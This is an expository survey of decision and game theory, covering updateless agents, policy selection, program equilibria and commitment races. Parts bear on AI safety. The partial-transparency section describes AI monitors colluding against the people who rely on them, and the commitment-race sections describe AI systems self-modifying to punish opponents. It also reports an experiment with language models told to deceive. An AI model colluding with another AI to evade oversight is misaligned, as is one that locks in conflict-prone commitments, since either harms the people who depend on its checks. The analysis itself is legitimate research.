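If the human knew that the agent would write 5 whatever it foresaw, the human would write 5 too, and the agent would do better. But an agent that always writes 5 gets nothing against a simple program that always writes 9, where it should clearly write 1. The agent foresees a 9 from both the human and the program, so to respond well it also has to know whether the other player wrote 9 because it expected the agent to give way.

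Commenters on Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* debate the same difficulty in Chicken. One suggests that an updateless agent should crash into an opponent who became reckless only to exploit it, because an opponent who foresaw this would not become reckless. Another argues that a human shouldn't swerve against a proof-based agent with vastly more computing power, because the agent would simulate the human going straight and swerve. The first commenter then concedes that the human can rely on this by assuming that the agent's axioms are consistent, which the agent itself can't prove. Like Slepnev's predictor, the human has less computing power than the agent but makes a stronger assumption.

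### Choosing a policy before thinking too much

Updateless agents do well with transparent boxes because they act on a policy that doesn't depend on what they see. The equivalent in Drescher's problem would be to choose a policy before calculating what the predictor did, but the agent would still need some beliefs about how that calculation might turn out.

A method called logical induction can supply them. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, a logical inductor sets prices for mathematical statements as if they were stocks, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The prices serve as probabilities. They must be good enough that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits by betting against them.

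Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses such an inductor in two stages. An agent with time for n steps of thought first runs the inductor for a much shorter time, f(n), and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps, and the policy determines how it acts on the results. One of Demski's examples is f(n) = log(n), so an agent with a million steps would choose its policy after about 20 (using base 2).

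In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the predictor thinks for longer than f(n) but less than n. The agent can eventually calculate the prediction, but not yet when it chooses its policy. At that point it still treats the prediction as depending on its policy, so it chooses to take one box. The predictor has enough time to reproduce this early choice, so it fills the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box, the agent can take both almost 5% of the time, which is worth about $50 extra on average.

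The method also handles counterfactual mugging when the coin is a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. The agent pays as long as f(n) is too short for it to work out the digit.

In another of Demski's examples, a designer runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. Once it knows that it exists, it has no reason to plant. Policy selection works if the agent chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, but an agent that starts with axioms about itself may already know enough to infer this.

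The infra-Bayesian agent from the previous section also compares whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the environment receives both the chosen policy and the action drawn from it, so a predictor can respond to the policy directly. But the agent updates its beliefs and chooses a policy again after every observation, so it has no equivalent of Demski's early deadline.

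### When to stop thinking

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", partly because it gives no principled way to choose f. If the agent chooses its policy too late, it already knows what the predictor did, and if it chooses too early, its beliefs are too poor to support a sensible policy. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs only in the long run, and Demski points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that it guarantees almost nothing about the early stages.

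In a comment on Demski's original post, Richard Ngo suggested running the inductor for an even shorter time, f(f(n)), and using the result to decide how to use the beliefs at f(n). Soto replied that this doesn't remove the trade-off, because the earliest beliefs, which now matter most, are also the worst. An agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them or was lucky in its starting beliefs. Soto concludes that the general problem can't be solved, although some rules may work well in the situations agents actually meet.

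Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why mathematical knowledge is harder to handle than observations. In simple models of updateless agents, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing. It can fix a complete policy at the beginning, and its later selves only have to follow it. An agent that is still learning mathematics will become more capable, so its early self has to hand control to a later self that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant treats this as the same kind of problem that people face in directing an AI system more powerful than they are.

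One proposed solution is for the agent to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. A commenter on Soto's post favours this because the agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Such an agent would take one box when the boxes are transparent, but in Drescher's problem it would calculate the prediction and take both. The commenter accepts some losses of this kind. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between observing and calculating, and that all other agents would pass up the advantages of ignoring some of their calculations.

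*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether full updatelessness is achievable, as opposed to the partial version that policy selection provides. The partial version probably has a weakness too. In the "troll bridge" problem, which Demski describes and credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. But if the agent crosses only as a random experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually convince itself that crossing always leads to 0, however slowly f grows. Paul Christiano doubted the argument in the comments, and Demski agreed that it needed more checking.

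### Is the problem unfair?

No method of making decisions can succeed in every problem, because a problem could be designed to penalize anyone who uses that method. Chris Leong, who began the forum discussion on fairness, starts from a common definition, that a problem is fair if the result depends only on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, but Leong argues that Drescher's isn't, because its predictor can reliably predict only agents below a certain level of complexity.

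Other participants were divided. One had defined three formal classes of fair problems and found that Drescher's problem fits none of them. Another imagined a long series of such problems in which the predictor can study all the earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy regardless of the agent's source code, so only the policy would matter.

The complaint is weaker than it seems, at least in Slepnev's model. Suppose an agent has unlimited computing power, but the first line of its program tells it to take one box and stop. ZFC has a very short proof that this program takes one box, so the predictor fills the box. The predictor leaves the box empty for agents that use their computing power to find out the prediction and then act on it, but not for every agent that has such power.

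### The case for taking both boxes

A two-boxer can accept all of this and still hold that Drescher's agent chooses correctly. When it acts, the agent knows that the box is empty, so taking only that box would leave it with nothing. Lewis's reply to the one-boxers, that the million was never there for the two-boxer to take, is stronger here because the agent no longer has to guess whether the million is there.

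Neal defends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns in how people choose, but not when the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that the participant could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. Their choice might then determine what goes into the box, so even causal decision theory recommends taking only one box. This exception doesn't help Drescher's agent, because the predictor forecasts by general reasoning and never runs the agent, which therefore has no reason to wonder whether it is in a simulation.

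Two-boxers can draw a further argument from Slepnev's model. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor's forecasts are reliable. An agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor can reasonably ignore any link between the forecast and its own choice. But this argument applies only to agents whose axioms are too weak, not to an agent that has good evidence of the predictor's record and takes both boxes anyway because it has calculated what is inside.

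The dispute matters less to someone designing an agent before the prediction is made. Soares and Fallenstein note that causal decision theory recommends giving in to a blackmailer who has already released the virus, but also recommends building agents that would refuse. By the same reasoning, a designer who follows causal decision theory would build an agent that takes one box. A single line of code is enough to do this for Drescher's predictor. But an agent that will face many different problems needs a general rule for which of its own conclusions to ignore, and the designer has to write that rule without knowing what those conclusions will be.

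## Agents whose reasoning others can read

A designer who writes such a rule into an agent also has to consider who else will read the rule. An agent is transparent to the extent that others can read its reasoning, code or dispositions. Reading an agent goes further than predicting what it will do, because the reader learns how it decides and therefore how it would respond to each move an opponent might make.

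Someone who has watched Row swerve 50 times can predict that Row will swerve today without knowing why. Someone who has read Row's rule, "swerve if the other car is going straight", also knows that Row would go straight against a driver who swerves, and can choose their own move to get the response they want. But reading an agent's rule doesn't always let the reader predict its move. The rock-paper-scissors robot, for example, chooses at random.

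### The same openness in three games

Each line in the tables below is a rule that Row might follow. Column reads the rule, then picks whichever cell in that line gives Column the higher payoff. If the rule depends on Column's move, Row can foresee that move.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0.

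| Row's rule | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Do what Column does** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Column defects against both rules that ignore its move. Against a Row that copies its move, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates and Row also gets 2. If Column couldn't read Row's rule and assumed that Row's move didn't depend on its own, it would defect, and the copying Row would get 1.

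In the earlier game of matching pennies, each player writes a 1 or a 2, and Row wins a dollar if the numbers match.

| Row's rule | Column writes 1 | Column writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Write 1** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Write 2** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Toss a fair coin** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Column can read Row's reasoning, Row loses every time, however complicated its method. For example, if Row based its choices on the digits of pi, Column could look up the same digits. Row can protect itself only by randomising, as in rock-paper-scissors.

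In Chicken, the effect of being read depends on the rule.

| Row's rule | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Always go straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Do the opposite of Column** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |

As before, Row gets 4 if Column sees that Row is committed and 2 if Column sees that Row is flexible. Yet the flexible rule gives Row at least as much as commitment does for any given move by Column.

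### Constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that self-interest can support morality. He compares two dispositions. Straightforward maximisers always take the action that benefits them most, given what others do. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people who seem likely to cooperate in return, even though defecting would benefit them more, and defect against everyone else. Parfit's driver gives rides only to constrained maximisers. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009) summarises Gauthier's conclusion that it is rational, under certain conditions, to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility.

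The conditions concern how well people can read each other. Suppose that people meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Let r be the proportion who are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. A constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one fails to notice, and gets exploited, with probability q. In all other cases both players defect. The average payoffs are then

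- constrained maximisers: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximisers: 1 + 2rq

Constrained maximisers cooperate only with people they take to be constrained too, while straightforward maximisers always defect. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, q the chance that a constrained maximiser misreads a straightforward one and is exploited, and r the constrained share of the population. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and exploitation gives the exploiter 3 and the victim 0. Constrained maximisers then do better on average when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r. If half the population is constrained, p has to be more than three times q, and if only a tenth is, p has to be more than 11 times q. With half the population constrained, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, constrained maximisers average 1.40 and straightforward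 ones 1.10. If people are harder to read, so that p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the averages swap.

This calculation assumes that everyone else's disposition is fixed. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, constraint is the better choice only if more than one person in eight is already constrained. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's model to allow for accidental exploitation, but still finds the argument defective as an account of strategic choice. The argument may apply only to a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers, not to a population of rational people who are all choosing their dispositions.

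The economist Ken Binmore and other critics objected that the gains come from looking constrained, which someone might fake. In the example where constrained maximisers average 1.40, a lone impostor averages 1 plus the probability of fooling a constrained partner. An impostor therefore does better than a constrained maximiser if the deception works more than 40% of the time. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at detecting impostors. But impostors have just as much reason to get better at avoiding detection, so his argument depends on which skill is easier to acquire.

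### Translucent players

Gauthier described people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) uses the word for players whose change of plan might become known before they act.

Halpern and Pass open with an example in which two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suppose suing gains a firm $1 million and being sued costs it $20 million. Suing is a dominant strategy, so on the usual analysis both firms sue and each loses $19 million. But each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and that discussion might leak. Suppose each firm expects the other to sue only in response to a leak. If ε is the probability of a leak, suing is worth 1 − 20ε million dollars on average and not suing is worth zero, so neither firm should sue if ε exceeds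 5%. Halpern and Pass suggest that two countries might similarly benefit from spying on each other.

*Translucent Players (2016)* applies the idea to social dilemmas. A player who switches strategy may believe that, with probability α, the other will detect this and switch too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting against someone who would otherwise cooperate is then worth 3 − 2α. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is the better choice if α exceeds one half.

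Defection is dominant only if the opponent's action stays fixed whatever the player chooses, and a translucent player can't assume that. Halpern and Pass therefore use a weaker test, which rules out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff from some alternative. Cooperation passes, because its best payoff is 2 and the worst payoff from defecting is 1. They prove that if players can hold any beliefs about how others would react, common belief in one another's rationality rules out only the strategies eliminated by applying this test repeatedly. Rational players may therefore cooperate, but whether they do depends on what they believe about leaks. A firm that thinks its boardroom is secure, for example, will still sue.

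### Programs that cooperate with each other

*Math for AI safety* points out that programs can be transparent to each other in a way that people can't, because each can receive the other's complete source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s, when Binmore imagined players as programs that exchange code before a game. Binmore still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. But Howard and McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot.

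The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz reached the same result in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. The same game without readable code has no cooperative equilibrium.

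Program equilibria can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these outcomes include mutual defection. In Chicken, they include mutual swerving and each driver's favourite outcome, so the drivers still prefer different equilibria.

CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents (2016)* points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the code does. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that do this would simulate each other forever.

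#### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided PA proves nothing false. Against a copy of itself, it seems to need a proof about a proof about a proof, without end. Slepnev showed that it cooperates anyway:

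1. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then FairBot cooperates. PA can establish this from the code.
2. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, applies to any statement X. If PA proves "if PA proves X, then X is true", then PA proves X.
3. Let X be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". Step 1 meets the theorem's condition, so PA proves X. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate, even though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because each searches for a proof of cooperation and not of defection. They can do this even if their designers used different programming languages.

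FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get a payoff of 3. PrudentBot, from the same paper, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this check, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. The extra check requires stronger axioms than PA. FairBot defects against a defector only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and that failure can't be proved in PA without assuming that PA is consistent.

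Simulation can also work if it is sure to stop. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria (2022)* discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other in equilibrium. If the probability is 5%, their chain of simulations runs for about 20 steps on average and ends in cooperation.

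### When mutual reading ends in defection

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search only for proofs of up to k characters. One, called the wary program here, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, much like FairBot. Another, the trusting program, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

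If k is large, two wary programs cooperate with each other, while two trusting programs defect. This is surprising because the trusting program never defects against an opponent that would have cooperated with it, and neither of two trusting programs seems to have any reason to defect first. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two wary programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

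A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length explains both results. A trusting program defects if it finds a proof that its copy will defect, so if both programs found a proof of mutual defection, both would defect. The theorem guarantees that a fairly short proof of mutual defection exists. If k is only 10, the proof is too long for either program to find, so both cooperate and get 2. If k is large enough, both find the proof, defect and get 1, so their greater ability to reason about each other halves their payoffs.

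A short search is a poor defence, however. With k = 10, the trusting program can't prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. Critch and colleagues compare the trusting program to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other, and suggest that such institutions switch to something like the wary rule before opening themselves to inspection.

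Critch and colleagues conjectured that a wary program would defect against a trusting one and the trusting one would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs aren't exact mirror images if the proof system treats the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" differently. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture for a proof system in which swapping the symbols turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. In such a system, the programs must make opposite moves. The wary program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets a payoff of 3, while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

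Another of Critch and colleagues' programs defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". As an easy exercise, they asked what happens when it plays against a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues showed that this is wrong. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect would also prove the statement, and so make the program defect. Löb's theorem then applies again, and the program defects even though its opponent always cooperates.

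### Partial transparency

Most agents can see only part of how another agent works. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a signal about its opponent's code. They make Binmore's objection precise by proving that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but produces the same signal, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. Bobble's AI, for example, could act differently without changing its signal if it could tell Alice's test from the real transaction.

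They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which programs that earned more became more common. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. Each program cooperated if the signal made it likely enough that its opponent was a kind it was programmed to cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was only 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation, but requiring certainty made full transparency necessary.

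These figures come from signals based on how the programs behave. Signals based on similarities in their code gave somewhat different thresholds. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about proof lengths that logicians haven't settled. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single sharp threshold.

Cooperation between the players isn't always good for others. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer neither reporting to both reporting, mutual cooperation is collusion against the people relying on them. Those people would want the systems to know less about each other.

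### Language models as readers and writers

Programs that analyse other programs have not always done well in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

Language models can often predict how a program will behave by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless text. Strategies that used randomness were harder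 to classify.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players. In each of ten runs, the players submitted new programs ten times, and each pair of programs played ten rounds. The players could study the opponent's previous program before writing, and the programs could read each other's current code. Some players were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

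The deceptive players attempted exploitation most often but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The honest players lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. In a simulation of long-run competition based on these scores, a population of honest players was stable, and so was a population of deceptive players. But the plain payoff-maximisers displaced both other types in the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

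It is unclear how much of this was due to readable code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of submissions and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple rules such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Such rules can sustain cooperation in repeated play even when players can't read each other's code.

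Glass's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of transparency because the decisions don't depend on past moves. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of nine strategies played dictator once against every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

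| Strategy | Strategies that shared with it, out of nine | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 59.1 |
| Always share | 5 | 48.1 |
| Always take | 1 | 40.4 |

The conditional strategy in the first line had the highest score of the nine, and always taking had the lowest. Two other language models agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the result doesn't depend much on which model read the strategies, though it may depend on a tendency the models share. When two copies of the conditional strategy meet, sharing and taking are equally consistent with the text, and the model chose sharing. FairBot's code settles the same question by proof, but Glass attributes this choice to the model interpreting the strategies rather than to the strategies.

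Players in Glass's game also can't misrepresent how they will decide, because the document that others read determines their decision. Outside the game, a company can publish a cooperative policy and then act differently.

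## Commitment races

If a company could not depart from its published policy, publishing it would be a commitment, and anyone who read it before choosing their own policy would be a follower. In Chicken the leader gets 4 and the follower gets 2, so each side would rather publish its own policy than read the other's. Each would also rather publish early, before it learns something that would make it give way. Two sides that reason like this are in a commitment race.

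### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that choose solely by the expected consequences of their actions. They don't care how a situation came about, so they respond to an opponent who has deliberately thrown out the steering wheel just as they would to one whose steering has failed. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists and argues as follows:

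1. A consequentialist gives in to any credible threat or commitment it learns of, unless the damage to its reputation would cost it more.
2. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
3. An agent that commits before learning of the other's commitments can therefore largely control what the other does.
4. So each agent has a reason to commit early, even though it would choose a better commitment if it learned more first.
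5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make commitments that clash, and then neither can back down.

All the agents would gain if everyone took longer to learn before committing, but each gains by going a little sooner than the rest.

As with Schelling's letters, "before" refers to what each side knows, not to the calendar. If Row commits in March and Column commits in June without having heard, the result is the same as if they had committed simultaneously. But if Column works out in February what Row will do in March, Column becomes the follower before Row acts. An agent that is good at predicting others' commitments therefore has less time to make its own.

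Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that think about this for a while and then modify themselves to resist bullying and punish it heavily. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard rules for sharing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

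Suppose there are 10 units of some resource, and the first system can use all of them but the second can use only 5. The Nash solution gives each system 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 6⅔ and the second 3⅓, two thirds of the most each could use. If the first system insists on 6⅔ and the second on 5, their claims add up to 11⅔. By the time they meet, perhaps many years later, each has already bound itself to punish the other.

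One objection is that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people can seldom bind themselves at will, whereas a program can do so by changing its code. Its commitments may also be more convincing to others. Kokotajlo heard about a toddler who used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it.

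Another objection is that a highly intelligent system would foresee the clash. Kokotajlo answers that the system is under pressure to commit early, when it may not yet be intelligent in the relevant ways. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was big, but in 2020 added a note calling it one of the most important things to think about.

### A one-shot race

The simplest model of a race has the same payoffs as Chicken. Each player either commits or waits. A lone committer gets 4 and the other player gets 2. If both wait, they reach a compromise worth 3 to each, and if both commit, each gets −C. Let x be the probability that the other player commits. The average payoffs are then

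- committing: 4(1 − x) − Cx
- waiting: 3(1 − x) + 2x

These are equal when x = 1/(C + 3). In the symmetric equilibrium, each player commits with that probability. As in Chicken, there are also two asymmetric equilibria, in which one player always commits and the other always waits.

| Payoff if both commit | Each player commits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time in 3 | 1 time in 9 |
| −5 | 1 time in 8 | 1 time in 64 |
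| −95 | 1 time in 98 | 1 time in 9,604 |
| −995 | 1 time in 998 | 1 time in 996,004 |

The worse a double commitment is for the players, the less often they commit, and the effect is strong enough that the average damage falls. When a double commitment has a payoff of −95, the possibility of one lowers each player's average payoff by only about 0.01 per play. On these figures, commitment races would be only a minor concern.

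### What could make real races worse

The equilibrium assumes that each player knows exactly how likely the other is to commit. With C at 95, a player should commit if it thinks the other's chance of committing is below 1 in 98, or about 1%. Suppose both players estimate that chance at 0.5%. Committing then seems to be worth about 3.5 and waiting about 3, so both commit and disaster is certain. If both had estimated 2%, both would have waited. The outcome depends on a small difference in beliefs about a rare event, and each player must form those beliefs before seeing much of the other.

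Martín Soto pointed out in 2024 that even thinking about an opponent's incentives can reveal what the opponent will do. An agent that fears becoming the follower may therefore stop thinking and commit at once, when its beliefs are least reliable.

A larger prize also raises the risk. If a lone committer got 20 instead of 4, with C at 95, each player would commit about 15% of the time, and both would commit about once in 45 plays. Even a small risk adds up if agents race often. At one disaster in 9,604 plays, the chance of at least one in 10,000 plays is 65%.

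The two sides may also have different amounts to lose. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that an agent with sufficiently extreme preferences or beliefs may find the risk of conflict worth taking, even though conflict turns out badly for everyone. If a double commitment is worth −5 to Row and −95 to Column, then in the mixed equilibrium Row commits one time in 98 and Column one time in eight, because each player's rate has to keep the other indifferent. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to such cases, since Row seems far more likely to be reckless, having less to lose.

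### Bargaining with commitments

Economists studied clashing commitments long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1982 Vincent Crawford modelled two bargainers who each decide whether to attempt a commitment before they know how much they would lose by backing down. He showed that both may rationally try, and that some negotiations then end in deadlock even though both sides would have preferred a compromise.

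In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found that the problem can be much worse than in the one-shot race above. Suppose two players are dividing $10. Each can try to commit to taking all of it, and an attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one attempt succeeds, that player gets everything. If both succeed, neither gets anything, and if none succeeds, they split the money equally. Trying to commit raises a player's average payoff by

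- 5q if the other player doesn't try
- 5q(1 − q) if the other player does

Both amounts are positive when q is between 0 and 1, so each player should try to commit regardless of what the other does, as long as trying costs less than either amount. With q at 0.9, both players end up committed 81% of the time, and each averages 95 cents instead of $5. Ellingsen and Miettinen also let the players choose how much to demand. They proved that if commitments sometimes fail and cost a little to attempt, this kind of conflict is the only outcome left after repeatedly eliminating strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

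Fear of disaster doesn't restrain these players because they get nothing whether they give way to a committed opponent or end up in deadlock. In the one-shot race, by contrast, a player who gives way still gets 2. A player who commits but leaves the other side a reasonable share therefore gives it more reason not to commit too.

The players might do better if their commitments could depend on each other's. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Nigel Howard first studied such commitments in a 1971 book, although in his version only one player at a time could make its action conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a later version, published in 2010 by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, in which every player's commitment can depend on the others' commitments. Players can also decline to commit and play the original game.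 Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem, meaning that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. With two players, conditional commitments can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, as program equilibria can.

Conditional commitments help in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a pair of them can lead to mutual cooperation, which no one-sided commitment can do. They resolve little in Chicken, because the drivers still prefer different equilibria and can race to impose them. DiGiovanni likewise distinguishes problems in which the agents want the same outcome and only need a way to reach it from bargaining problems, in which they want different outcomes.

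Adding an escape clause is not enough either. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so each may learn of the other's demand too late. Each could have included a clause to drop its demand if the other's was incompatible. But an opponent who saw that clause would have good reason to demand a lot, so each AI may prefer to leave it out.

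### Refusing unfair demands

An agent can discourage bullying by refusing unfair demands only often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Under a rule Yudkowsky has proposed, a responder who thinks $5 each is fair accepts a demand for more than $5 with a probability just under $5 divided by the amount demanded. The averages below are rounded and ignore the "just under".

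| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

A proposer who knows the rule can't gain by demanding more than $5. The responder still gets something from most unfair proposals, whereas a responder who rejected them all would get nothing. The rule also makes a deal more likely when the two sides disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, the AI that considered 5 units fair would accept the other's demand for 6⅔ about three times in four instead of going to war.

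The same method works in Chicken. Suppose a driver considers a payoff of 3 each fair and meets an opponent who has visibly committed to going straight. If a crash is worth −95 to each, the driver needs to go straight slightly more often than one time in 99 to bring the opponent's average below 3. The driver then averages about 1.02, compared with 2 for always swerving. Anyone following the rule has to accept that loss, and an occasional crash, to deter opponents who take the rule into account.

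DiGiovanni objects that some opponents won't take the rule into account. The driver adopted it to avoid being influenced by the opponent's commitments, and the opponent may have committed early for the same reason. The rule would solve the problem if nearly all capable agents followed it and agreed about what is fair. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect this, because agents that have learned to bargain with different partners may develop different methods. Even agents with the same decision theory may model the situation differently.

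Yudkowsky has also suggested that each side start from its own idea of a fair deal and then make concessions in steps. If a side thinks the fair deal is worth 100 to each, its next offer might be worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other side, and the one after that 96 and 98. Each step leaves both sides with less than that fair deal would, so neither gains by adopting a self-serving idea of fairness. Two sides with moderately different ideas of fairness can still reach a deal.

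But an opponent may refuse to take part in this procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an AI with alien goals that expects a friendlier AI to back down in an ordinary conflict. The alien AI worries that the friendlier one would demand more if it knew that the procedure would prevent the worst outcomes. The friendlier AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded under other circumstances, which is harder than proving what it will do.

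### Commitments that stay revocable

Another proposal is to make every commitment revocable for a fixed period, after which it becomes binding unless withdrawn. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each. Before a commitment's period ends, the agent that made it must submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. The agent that committed later can make its decision depend on the earlier agent's decision, but not the reverse.

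Suppose two drivers register, one second apart, commitments to go straight, and each has a minute to reconsider. The second driver submits "withdraw, unless the first driver withdraws". The first submits "keep". When the system opens the decisions, the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, so they get payoffs of 4 and 2. Without the delay they would have crashed. The delay also gives agents time to notice clashes that weren't obvious, such as one between two definitions of bullying.

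The decisions have to be sealed because otherwise the drivers would race to be the first to reveal a firm decision to keep their commitments. Even with sealed decisions, the second driver might keep its commitment, either because it hopes the first will lose its nerve or because it wants a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents could also reveal their decisions early through a trusted go-between, and the delay doesn't remove the advantage of registering first. The biggest difficulty is that the system works only if agents can't easily commit somewhere else, and a powerful agent that expects to win races has little reason to join.

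### Disclosing private information

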